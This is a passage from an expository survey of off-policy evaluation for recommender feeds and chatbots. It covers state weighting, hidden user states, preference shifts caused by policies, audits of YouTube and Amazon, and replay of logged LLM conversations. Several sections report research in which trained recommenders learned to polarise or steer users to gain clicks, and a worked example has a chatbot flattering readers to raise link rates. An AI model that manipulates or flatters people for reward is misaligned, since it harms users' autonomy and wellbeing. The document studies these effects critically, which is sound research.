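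The resulting program put a plate on the counter beside its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found the separate steps of this behaviour in the log, but no game in which a player had combined them.

They then tested the program with 10 people, collecting 30 games of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen. The program earned more than one that imitated the logged players, one that imitated only the 10 best games, and one trained with simulated partners. It also earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. The researchers take this as a sign of better coordination, but some increase was inevitable because nobody can deliver a soup until the first one has cooked.

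A second experiment provides better evidence of influence. Soups made only of tomatoes again earned double, and players could block each other's way in the kitchens. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 new games in each kitchen. One player knew about the bonus, while the other knew only that they were missing information, so these logs probably did include attempts at influence. The researchers added a neural network that inferred the partner's current strategy from the last few steps. The program learned to block the way to the onions, but only while its partner seemed to be heading for them.

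This program outscored versions without the added network when paired with humans, but all the versions scored about the same with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. The program's advantage therefore seems to have come from changing what people did, not from cooking better on its own.

These results support both sides of the argument about logs. The program learned to steer people from 25 recorded games, none of which contained the plate tactic. A company that trains a policy on its logs to maximise engagement could likewise end up with a policy that influences users in a way its staff had neither thought of nor looked for. It is therefore risky to assume that a policy is safe because each of its actions is familiar.

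However, Hong and colleagues had the program play with people to find out whether the tactics worked. Weighting whole logged games could not have replaced that test, because even if the logged players had made the program's preferred move nine times out of ten, they would have matched it throughout a 400-step game about once in two quintillion games. The algorithm's estimates of future reward were good enough to choose between moves, but it was designed to lower some of them. The researchers also warn that their findings may not hold in realistic settings such as dialogue, because the game is much simpler.

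### Weighting states instead of histories

The algorithm could join pieces of different games because it relied on the assumption that the partner's response depends only on the current state of the kitchen. Under this assumption, a plate on the counter has the same effect whether someone left it there by mistake or on purpose. The same assumption can make off-policy evaluation possible for long sequences.

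Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, replace the weight of a whole history with the product of two ratios. One compares how often the two policies leave users in a given state, and the other is the usual weight for the action taken there. If d_π(s) is the long-run share of visits that users make in state s under policy π, the value of the target policy is

V(π) = E₀[ (d_π(s) / d_π₀(s)) × (π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) × r ],

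where E₀ is the average over logged visits.

Suppose a sensational story leaves readers of the feed keyed up until their next visit. Keyed-up readers click on a sensational story with probability 0.30 instead of 0.20, and nothing else about the past matters. Readers are keyed up on 10 per cent of visits under the logging policy and would be on 60 per cent under the target policy. The state ratio is therefore 0.6/0.1 = 6 for keyed-up readers and 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for the rest.

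The target policy's true click rate is 0.200. Weighting each visit only by its action gives 0.170, because this doesn't correct for readers being keyed up less often in the log than under the target policy. Weighting by both state and action gives the correct 0.200, with a standard error of about 0.009 over 50,000 visits. The largest weight is 6 × 6 = 36, no matter how many visits each reader makes.

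In this example the feed's last choice determines the reader's state, so the state ratios are easy to calculate. Usually an analyst must estimate them from the log. Liu, Tang and colleagues do this using a condition that the correct ratios must satisfy. If each logged visit's state ratio is multiplied by its action weight, the average product over all visits that lead to a given state must equal that state's ratio. In the example, visits that leave a reader keyed up all have an action weight of 6, and the state ratios before them average 1, so the ratio for the keyed-up state is 6. For large problems, the method searches for a function that satisfies this condition across the whole log.

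Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that if the state and action ratios have an upper limit, the variance of the estimated total reward can grow with only the square of the length of the interaction instead of exponentially. Kallus and Uehara combine state ratios with a model that predicts future rewards. Like the doubly robust estimator for single actions, their estimator approaches the correct answer if either the ratios or the model is right.

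State weighting works well when users reach the same state by many routes, because the log then contains many visits to that state even if it lacks the target policy's usual sequences. It doesn't help when the sequence itself defines the state. For the alerts, the state that matters is having just seen five sensational stories in a row, so the state ratio is again 7,776.

### When the log does not record the user's state

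The method also requires the recorded state to contain everything about the user's past that affects what happens next. Suppose the operator doesn't know that five sensational stories in a row have a special effect, and uses only the most recent story as the state. Among logged readers whose fifth story was sensational, the four before it were too for only one in 10,000. Under the target policy, that share would be 13 per cent. The estimator treats all these readers alike and predicts that 5.0 per cent will accept the alerts, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The true figure is 8.5 per cent. Whole-sequence weighting would at least have been right on average, whereas this estimate is biased in a way its small standard error doesn't reveal.

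Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), working at Netflix and Cornell, estimate the effect of a permanent change to a service from a short experiment in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*. Their method learns how users move from one state to the next during the experiment and projects those movements forward. It can therefore include the effects of exposure that continues after the experiment, which surrogates measured at the end of the experiment miss. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the recorded state being rich enough, and they tested it on simulated data.

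A service can record what people watched and when they left, but it doesn't directly observe their preferences, trust or mood. Adding more of the past to the state reduces the chance of leaving out something important but makes each state rarer. Zhang and Jiang (2025) point out in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* that if the entire history becomes the state, the ratios again grow exponentially with length.

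Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, propose a compromise for people whose condition is partly hidden, such as users of a health app that doesn't record their mood. They weight each reward by only the most recent actions:

V̂ₖ(π) = average over users i and visits t of (wᵢ,ₜ₋ₖ × … × wᵢ,ₜ) × rᵢ,ₜ.

Ignoring older actions does little harm if their effects have faded. Accounting for more past actions (a larger k) reduces bias but increases variance, so the best k depends on how quickly those effects fade. Hu and Wager measure this by how long the difference between two users' conditions takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size.

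Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data. With the feed's largest weight of 6, their bound implies that halving the error takes about 14 times as much data if the forgetting time is one visit, and about 2,000 times as much if it is five. They prove that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case without further assumptions. Their hard case closely resembles the alerts example. A hidden condition usually advances one stage each time the user receives a treatment and returns to the start when the user misses one, and only the final stage changes the outcome.

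The approach also assumes that people eventually forget. It would not apply to a reader who permanently lost trust in the site or acquired a lasting taste for sensational stories. Chandak and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that treat all of a user's interactions with a system as one long sequence, because these methods assume that every state can recur.

Another option is to fit a model of the hidden states to the log and simulate the target policy in it. Zhang and Jiang prove that this can work without exponential amounts of data if the log covers the hidden states well and each observation carries enough information about the current hidden state. A short questionnaire on every visit might supply such observations. Zhang and Jiang also prove that, under these same conditions, methods that consult the target policy only on logged histories can fail if the policy's choices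 depend on the past, as a chatbot's do. Zhu and Lu (2026) obtain better guarantees in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* by assuming a form of smoothness, which lets the analyst learn about one hidden state from similar ones.

Good coverage of the hidden states is not always enough. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a game with two hidden lanes. At every step, a player can stay in the current lane or pass through a gate that leads to a known lane. The reward depends on the final lane, and the only unknown is which lane a player enters by choosing "stay" on the first move. The target policy always stays, so its value depends entirely on this unknown. The logged players spend plenty of time in both lanes, but a game is informative about it only if the player never used a gate.

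In games of 24 steps, this happens about once in 22,000 games. Even the best possible estimator needs 143,982 logged games to identify the target policy's value with 90 per cent reliability, compared with 43 for games of four steps. Jajoo designed the game to be a worst case, and ordinary services may be much easier to evaluate. If the analyst can run the target policy, seven games are enough, however long the games are.

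## Preference change caused by the policy being scored

A feed can change its readers' preferences even if no particular sequence of stories has a special effect. Someone who sees sensational stories every week may come to want more of them. Replay and single-visit weighting miss this change even when the log has many responses to every item, because they correct only for how often the logging policy chose each item. The responses still come from people whom that policy had been serving.

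### The readers behind a click rate

The sensational story in the invented feed has a click rate of 0.20. Suppose this is an average over two kinds of reader. Ten per cent are "hooked" and click on a sensational story with probability 0.65, while everyone else clicks with probability 0.15:

0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.20.

Both kinds click on calm reports and opinion pieces at the usual rates. Now suppose that half of all readers would be hooked if the operator adopted the target policy. The click rate of the sensational story would rise to 0.40, and the target policy's value would be

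0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.284.

IPS still gives 0.164. Of the 1,000 logged rows with the sensational story, about 100 come from hooked readers. The weight of 6 corrects for how rarely the logging policy showed the story, but it applies equally to all 1,000 rows, so hooked readers still make up about a tenth of the weighted total. Replay has the same problem, because the rows it keeps are a random sample of the logged visitors.

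The true value is 14 standard errors above the estimate, and a longer log would only narrow the interval around 0.164. The usual checks would miss this error because the propensities are exact, the support is full and the weights average 1.

Even a log that recorded who was hooked would not be enough. The operator could work out that the target policy earns 0.134 clicks per visit from ordinary readers and 0.434 from hooked ones, so that

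V = 0.134 + 0.30h,

where h is the hooked share of readers. But the log contains h under the logging policy, and the formula needs h under the target policy. If h could be anything from 0 to 1, the value could be anything from 0.134 to 0.434.

Yahoo's researchers had a mild form of the same problem. Readers grew tired of the live policy's repetition, and the researchers had to adjust the live figures before replay would match them.

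### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the operator's log holds one randomly chosen visit from each of 10,000 readers. At least two explanations fit it equally well.

In a fixed-taste world, 10 per cent of readers are hooked by temperament, whatever the feed shows. In an exposure world, 2 per cent of readers are always hooked, 18 per cent never are, and the other 80 per cent are hooked whenever the last story they saw was sensational. In the exposure world, 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 10 per cent of readers are hooked under the logging policy, and 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 50 per cent would be under the target policy.

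| | Fixed-taste world | Exposure world |
|---|---|---|
| Hooked readers under the logging policy | 10% | 10% |
| Logged click rate, calm report | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logged click rate, opinion piece | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Logged click rate, sensational story | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hooked readers under the target policy | 10% | 50% |
| Value of the target policy | 0.164 | 0.284 |

Every possible row has the same probability in both worlds, and the rows are independent of each other, so any calculation that uses only this log will produce the same distribution of estimates in both. An estimator that is right in the fixed-taste world is 0.120 too low in the exposure world. One centred on the midpoint, 0.224, is off by 0.060 in each. More rows would not help, and neither would a column recording who was hooked, because the share of people hooked is 10 per cent in both worlds.

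In the exposure world, 0.164 is the target policy's click rate on each reader's first visit after the switch, when readers are still in the state the old feed left them in. From the second visit on, the rate is 0.284. A live test that counted only first visits would have the same error as the estimate from the log.

### Linking visits and varying the policy

The two worlds become distinguishable once the log links each reader's visits. In the exposure world, readers click on the next sensational story with probability 0.56 if their last story was sensational and 0.16 if it was not. In the fixed-taste world, the probability is 0.20 in both cases.

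If each of 10,000 readers made two consecutive visits, about 100 of them would see a sensational story both times. The operator should expect about 20 of those readers to click on the second visit in the fixed-taste world and 56 in the exposure world, and chance would rarely move either figure by more than ten. Because the feed picked the earlier story at random, that story must have caused the difference. Weighting each second visit by the feed's choices on both visits would give the right answer for the exposure world, 0.284, with a standard error of about 0.027.

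That works because a single story is enough to hook people in this example. Suppose instead that a reader's chance of being hooked depends on her last hundred stories, and equals 0.02 plus 0.8 times the share that were sensational. The logging policy gives nearly everyone a similar diet, typically 7 to 13 sensational stories in a hundred. Readers at those two extremes would click on the next sensational story with probabilities of 0.188 and 0.212. A large log could reveal that difference, but the target policy would show people about 60 sensational stories in a hundred. The analyst would have to extend a line fitted between 7 and 13 to 60, with no data to show whether it stays straight.

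An operator could get better evidence by varying the policy between people. Suppose one group of readers got 5 per cent sensational stories for several months and another got 20 per cent. If exposure changed their tastes, their click rates on sensational stories would end up at 0.18 and 0.24, whereas both would stay at 0.20 if tastes were fixed. The operator must run both groups at the same time, because otherwise an election or a scandal could produce the same difference.

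Douglas and colleagues study how a company can choose a logging policy in advance when it may not yet know which candidate policies it will want to score and also wants to serve its users well while it collects data. Their setting has no lasting effects, so randomising each visit separately is enough. To learn about slow changes in taste, a company has to keep different people on different mixtures for a long time. The analyst has to extrapolate less if one of those mixtures is close to the target policy, but the data collection then becomes more like the trial it was supposed to replace.

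A company might compare readers who chose different feeds for themselves instead of assigning feeds to them. This is ethically attractive because critics object that platforms run experiments on people without meaningful oversight or consent. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, 2021) tested the idea in four large comparisons on Twitter, each checking estimates based on users' own choices against a randomised experiment on the same population. All the estimates did poorly, and in all but one case they had the wrong sign.

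One line of work on data that nobody randomised is more hopeful. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an observer can estimate how far a platform steers what people consume, without choosing any of the platform's actions. It treats this as system identification, in which engineers infer how a system responds from records of its inputs and outputs. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule out such estimates, because it concerns logs of separate visits. It does mean that the conditions have to supply whatever information the data lack, so an operator would need some reason to believe they hold.

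### Estimators for drifting users

Some off-policy estimators allow for changing tastes. *When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) points out that ordinary IPS averages old behaviour with new. If a policy's value can change by at most k from one row to the next, the bias of IPS over t rows can be as large as k(t − 1)/2, so a longer log can make the estimate worse.

Their remedy is to use only the latest τ rows, or to give older rows exponentially less weight. For the window,

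V̂(π) = (1/τ) Σ wᵢrᵢ, with the sum over the latest τ rows.

The bias is then at most k(τ − 1)/2, however long the log is. The variance is proportional to 1/τ, so a short window follows changes closely but gives noisy estimates.

Jagerman and colleagues tested exponential weighting on a simulated user built from real data on music listening and web bookmarks. They divided real users into ten groups and had the simulated user move from one group's tastes to the next. On the music data, exponential weighting reduced the mean squared error from 0.0060 to 0.0015 when tastes changed gradually, and from 0.0078 to 0.0030 when they changed abruptly. Ordinary IPS was slightly better when tastes stayed the same.

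The simulated user's tastes changed on a fixed schedule, regardless of the recommendations. The theory likewise assumes that the distribution of contexts and rewards depends only on the date. A recent window would help the operator of the hypothetical feed if an election had hooked some readers halfway through the log. But a recent window cannot correct for readers whom the target policy would hook, because even the newest row comes from someone who had been reading the old feed.

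*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* presents an estimator, OPFV, that uses repeating patterns to predict a policy's value further ahead. To estimate the value next December, OPFV relies on rows from last December and gives them extra weight to make up for the rows from other months. If a twelfth of the rows are from December, it multiplies each one's usual importance weight by twelve. A fitted model accounts for effects that the season doesn't explain. The analyst can use days of the week or holidays in the same way, and the paper includes a procedure for choosing among these patterns.

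In simulations where rewards followed the seasons, OPFV estimated the next year's values more accurately than competing methods. The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained policies on a month of logs from the video app Kuaishou and scored them on the following month. The policy trained with OPFV reached a value of 1.67, measured as watch time as a fraction of video length, against 1.48 for the best of the older methods. But the values varied a lot across the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31 respectively, and were themselves off-policy estimates from the second month's log. Nobody showed the new policies' recommendations to viewers, so the test could not have detected any effect of those policies on what viewers wanted.

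OPFV assumes that the reward depends on the context, the action and the date. In the feed, it would therefore treat next December's readers as similar to last December's, although next December's would have spent the year with the target policy and last December's with the logging policy. OPFV cannot represent this difference. OPEN, the method of Chandak and colleagues, can allow for some change caused by the policy, but OPFV's developers criticise it for estimating past values and then extrapolating from them. They also note that no estimator is guaranteed to converge on a future value, since there is no data from the future.

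### Programs that learn to change their users

Many of the candidate policies an operator wants to score may change users' preferences, because training for long-term clicks can reward such changes, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines user tampering by comparing two runs of the same training process, one with real users and one with users whose preferences do not respond to recommendations. If the resulting policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the policy trained on real users is exploiting user tampering.

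The definition is hard to apply using a log because it refers to preferences that the system never records. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics.

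To test whether a standard algorithm would tamper, the researchers simulated five users and gave each one 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing items and 0.1 on anything else. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user received an item from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on her own side's items, up to a probability of 0.75. This simplifies a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

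The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward will eventually follow each action. The program learned a strategy with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing items, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it kept showing items she already liked. It also used the three stages on simulated users who were not included in its training.

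In the second stage, showing right-wing items to a strongly left-wing user for a quarter of the session loses about 0.3 clicks per recommendation, or a little over two clicks in total. The program recovers those clicks if her probability of clicking on left-wing items rises by more than 0.15 for the last 15 recommendations. Single-step weighting scores recommendations one at a time, so it would include the loss but not the later gain, and would underrate a policy that successfully manipulated people.

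Kasirzadeh and Evans designed their simulation so that the algorithm could influence users. Their result is therefore good evidence that an ordinary algorithm will find and use a way to influence users where one exists, but almost no evidence about how often one exists in real feeds. They say that their environment is far simpler than a commercial service and that testing the idea on real people would raise its own ethical questions.

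They also tested a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had the best average so far. It earned about as many clicks as the tampering policy. A live test that compared only total clicks would therefore have given little reason to prefer either policy, even though the tampering policy polarised users systematically and the crude one did so only by accident.

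A program can also change people without planning ahead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its users drift towards whatever it shows them. Under certain conditions it still learns what the users like, so accurate predictions don't show that a feed has left its users' tastes unchanged. In the same analysis, a recommender can polarise people more if it concentrates on items it already predicts they will like and tries fewer alternatives. If real services behave this way, the least randomised logs, which are already the hardest to use, may also come from the users whom the old policy had changed most.

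### Looking for influence in existing records

In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain why most of the usual measures cannot show from existing data whether commercial recommenders have changed people's tastes. The diversity of a person's recommendations and the average rating she gives, for example, describe what happened under one policy. In their model, each response depends on the user's original preferences, on everything she has seen and done on the service, and possibly on what other users did. To learn what the recommender contributed, an auditor has to know what would have happened if it had behaved differently.

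Some effects of that kind are fairly easy to measure. *Performative Power* (2022) considers how many people would stop consuming the top item on a two-slot page if the platform swapped it with the one below. This measures the platform's power over what people consume at that moment, and researchers have estimated such effects with A/B tests and natural experiments. These measurements do not show whether people's wants have changed, because moving the sensational story to a better position would raise its clicks whether tastes were fixed or changed with exposure.

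Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used about 51 million public ratings from 1998 to 2018 to try to measure a longer-term effect on Amazon book buyers. For each reader and category, such as thrillers or cookbooks, Rystrøm added up the reader's star ratings, weighting each by how well the book fitted the category. A reader's preferences counted as changed when this total fell from unusually high to unusually low by her own recent standards. The "Barrier-to-Exit" is the sum of the ratings she gave in between, weighted in the same way. A larger sum is meant to show that she had to do more to signal that her taste had changed.

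The barrier grew by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the two decades, after adjustment for how active each reader was. Recommendations that increasingly held people to their old tastes would produce such growth, but the data cannot show that they caused it, because they do not record what Amazon recommended and include no group of readers who bought books without recommendations. The range of books, the mix of customers and their rating habits also changed over the same period. Because the measure adds up stars, a 10 per cent rise in all ratings would raise it by 10 per cent even if nobody's taste changed.

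The measure can also be computed only for people who rated many books and then changed direction, about 50,000 of the 15 million users. Rystrøm acknowledges these problems and says the study is no "smoking gun". The trend it found could have come from a harmful recommender or from any of several harmless causes, and the ratings are not enough to distinguish between them.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the recommender's effect. It used 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, selected from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the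 real person had watched. Of the other three, one always played the top suggestion beside the current video, another picked at random from those suggestions, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the real person had chosen. The difference was small for people with centrist tastes and grew with the amount of far-right material in their history. Every 20 extra far-right videos among the first 60 widened it by at least half a standard deviation of the partisanship scale. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

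Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences mostly determine what they watch and that popular claims of manipulation by algorithms are overstated. Their design strongly supports a narrower conclusion. In early 2023, someone with a given history who let YouTube choose the next 60 videos would usually have seen milder material than the real person with that history went on to choose. Differences in taste cannot explain the difference, because the accounts started identical.

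However, the accounts had no tastes to change, and the histories they copied came from people who had already been using YouTube. The study defines a person's preference as the difference between what she watches and what an account that follows recommendations watches. In the invented feed, about 40 per cent of a hooked reader's clicks are on sensational stories, compared with 10 per cent for an automated account that reads whatever the logging policy shows. Under the study's definition, that difference would count as her preference in both worlds. In the exposure world, this would be misleading for four out of five hooked readers, who are hooked only because of the last story the feed showed them.

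Other evidence makes this less likely to be the full explanation at YouTube. Earlier studies that followed real viewers for months found that, on average, they did not watch more radical videos over time. The studies also found that those who watched such videos tended to consume similar material elsewhere, which suggests that many came to YouTube with their tastes already formed. However, this evidence covers only averages on one platform after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm. The automated accounts, for their part, compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

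### Whether readers wanted the change

Suppose the operator solved all these problems and knew that the target policy would earn 0.284 clicks per visit, 0.168 more than the current policy. Of this gain, 0.048 comes from showing present readers more of what they already click on, and 0.120 comes from getting new readers hooked.

An operator who had run a long live test could make this division by subtracting the single-visit estimate, 0.164, from the live result. If the propensities are right and nothing else changed in the meantime, the difference measures how much of the reward depends on the policy's effect on people. It measures that effect only in clicks, so it can't show whether the effect was good for anyone.

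Newly hooked readers would click with probability 0.65 whether they were glad of their new taste or regretted it. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Kleinberg and others in which a platform observes only engagement and treats it as a measure of benefit, and its users end up benefiting very little.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a drawback of scoring recommendations by a user's earlier preferences, one of the standards Carroll and colleagues use. If a user becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, a system that relied on her old preferences would keep showing her very little of it. To treat her fairly, the system would have to separate changes it had caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem. Carroll and colleagues try to solve it with their "natural" preferences.

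Someone would still have to judge whether the changes the feed caused were welcome. The operator could ask the readers, but their answers may depend on whether they are asked before or after the change. Suppose that 10 per cent of the newly hooked readers would have agreed in advance to a feed that made them click on sensational stories four times as often, and that 70 per cent say afterwards that they like it. These readers may have learned something about what they enjoy, or the feed may have changed the standards by which they judge it. An operator who recorded only clicks would have neither set of answers, and could not collect the earlier set once the new policy was running.

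## Logged conversations with language models

Suppose the operator of the invented feed adds a chatbot that discusses the news with readers, and later wants to replace its language model with a newer one. The operator can learn from thousands of recorded conversations with the old model. But while the feed chose among three items, the chatbot writes each reply from scratch, so almost every action in this log occurs only once.

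### The probability of a reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. The probability of a whole reply y, with L tokens, to a conversation x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

These logs are well suited to off-policy evaluation in one way, because the system randomised its choices and an operator who has kept the old model and its settings can calculate the exact propensity of any reply. But a reply's importance weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so two models can nearly agree on every token and still have no useful overlap. If the old model gave each token of a 200-token reply a probability of 0.5 and the new model gives each 0.45, the weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 0.0000000007.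 If the new model gives each token 0.55 instead, the weight is about 190 million.

Real models behave much like this. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model with itself on competition mathematics problems, with and without feedback on an earlier attempt. The logarithm of the probability ratio averaged 0.13 per token, so the two probabilities typically differed by about 14 per cent. Over a whole response, the logarithm averaged 142, a ratio of about 10⁶². The paper concludes that weighting whole responses is infeasible.

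Shorter actions help only a little. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. The weights in its logs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and self-normalised weighting could rely on a single logged attempt. These estimators used the old model's exact probabilities, which a company would lack if it had rented the model or deleted it.

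### Replaying a conversation

A simpler method is to show the new model the recorded conversations and grade its replies. This is fair for the first reply, because the user wrote her opening message before either model had influenced the conversation, but not for later ones, because she wrote her later messages in response to the old model.

Suppose a reader asks the feed's chatbot whether a proposed tram line is a good idea. The old model asks how she gets to work, and she says she has an hour's bus ride. The old model points out that the tram would halve her journey, and she writes that she is in favour. The operator then replays her three messages to the new model, which responds to the first by warning her that the tram will raise local taxes. Her other two messages still respond to the old model's question and its argument about journey time, neither of which came up in the replay. Anyone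 who judged the new model by her final message would credit it with persuading her to support the tram, even though it had argued against it.

When a logged chat is replayed to test a new model, the user's next message stays the same whatever the new model writes. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls such tests "static" because the model's response has no effect on later turns. Replay on a news log avoids this problem by discarding every row where the new policy would have acted differently. Doing the same with chats would leave almost no data, since the old and new models hardly ever write the same reply.

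*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested four systems that answered questions about a passage the questioner couldn't see. People held 1,446 live conversations with the systems and judged the answers. The usual test instead replays recorded conversations, keeping the original human answers in the history. On that test, GraphFlow scored higher than BERT, by 64.9 to 63.2. The human judges ranked BERT higher, finding 82.6 per cent of its answers correct compared with 81.0 per cent of GraphFlow's.

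The researchers also tried putting each system's own answers into the history. With the best system, 23 per cent of the recorded questions then no longer fitted the conversation or had a different correct answer. For example, one questioner had asked how a song fared, but the system had not named the song. The resulting scores still ranked all four systems in the same order as the human judges did, so a flawed replay may be good enough to rank systems by factual accuracy.

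Replaying logged user messages is less reliable when success depends on how the whole conversation develops. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models kept track of a user's changing requirements, using simulated users who reacted to whatever each model wrote. In cases where one model had passed and another had failed, the failing model passed 45.8 per cent of the time when given the user messages from the successful conversation, and the passing model failed 54.2 per cent of the time when given those from the failed one. Replaying messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed the result in only 3.6 per cent of cases. The average pass rate was almost the same with replayed messages (35.0 per cent) as with responsive users (36.5 per cent), so the averages would not have shown the problem.

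Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, found a smaller effect with messages from real people. They took five long conversations with role-playing chatbots and rewrote the chatbot's messages to be better or worse, keeping the people's messages unchanged. Four other models then continued each conversation. The models' scores on a five-point scale rose by about 0.21 after the improved histories and fell by about 0.13 after the degraded ones.

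The recorded messages are ambiguous evidence of influence even before anyone replays them. The reader may have favoured the tram all along and mentioned it late, or the old model may have convinced her. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), which analyses how people's requests develop over a conversation, acknowledges that its data on users' messages cannot distinguish late disclosure from learning or from a change caused by the model.

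### Scoring a few choices instead of the text

Describing each reply by a few broad choices instead of its wording can recover some overlap. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) did this in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, using a chatbot that analysed people's wearable data. They recorded which tool the chatbot used for each reply (web search, code, email or none) and whether the reply was concise or detailed, which gives eight possible actions. Seven students used the chatbot over 23 sessions and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars.

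The system had not saved its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate them from the conversation and the user's characteristics. For tool use, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. They then scored four policies with self-normalised and doubly robust estimators, capping the weights at 50.

A policy that always used a tool got the highest combined score, 0.304 (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for one that never did, though the intervals overlap. The researchers also separately estimated two components of the combined score, user satisfaction and a measure based on tool outcomes and engagement, and always using a tool did slightly worse than never using one on both. The combined score weights its components differently for people with high and low health literacy,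 and the ranking seems to depend on those weights.

Ozolcer and Bae also estimated that heavy tool use harmed people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Checking subgroups for harm that an average would hide is sensible, but they divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had at most one member. They call the results early findings and say they don't claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value, because they scored each turn separately. A student's rating of one reply doesn't show whether a month of coaching would make her healthier or more dependent on the coach.

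A larger study would still have to deal with what the labels leave out. Suppose the feed's chatbot gives concise and detailed replies equally often under both the old and the new model. Readers follow a link in the reply with probability 0.08 after a concise reply, 0.10 after a detailed one and 0.50 after a detailed one that flatters them. The old model flatters readers in a tenth of its detailed replies, and the new model in four fifths. An analyst who records only "concise" or "detailed" will give every row a weight of exactly 1 and estimate the new model's link rate as

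0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50) = 0.11.

The true rate is

0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.50) = 0.25.

The usual checks would not detect the error. Adding a label for flattery would fix it, but the analyst would have to suspect already that flattery mattered. Each extra label also leaves fewer rows for each combination of labels.

The estimate would be correct if each label covered the same mixture of replies under both policies. Ozolcer and Bae nearly meet this condition because they keep the language model fixed and vary only the tool and style. Their approach could help a developer decide when an existing chatbot should search the web, but it is much less suitable for comparing an old model with its replacement.

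Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, also keep the model fixed but retain more of the text. In their setting, a policy chooses an instruction, or prompt, for the model, which then writes a sentence for the user, such as a description of a film. The weight compares how likely the two policies are to produce a sentence similar to the one the user saw:

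w = π(sentences near s | x) / π₀(sentences near s | x).

A click on one sentence is thus evidence about every prompt that tends to produce similar sentences. Counting more sentences as "near" makes the weights smaller but adds bias if people respond to those sentences differently. The researchers trained prompt policies this way and report a fivefold improvement in a simulation based on film ratings. No real users responded to the sentences, so the test could not show whether sentences that a computer treats as similar affect people similarly.

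### Simulating the other side

Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses a world model instead of importance weights. The world model is a program trained on logs from older agents to predict what an agent will see after each command. In the simulation, the new agent reads a predicted observation and issues a command, the world model predicts the result, and this repeats until the task ends. Another part of the program predicts the reward.

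The world model uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it over 50 steps until it has a compressed description of the next observation. Diffusion produces the whole description together, so it avoids the problem a language model would have if it predicted the observation as text, where an early mistake would affect every later token. Errors can still build up from one command to the next.

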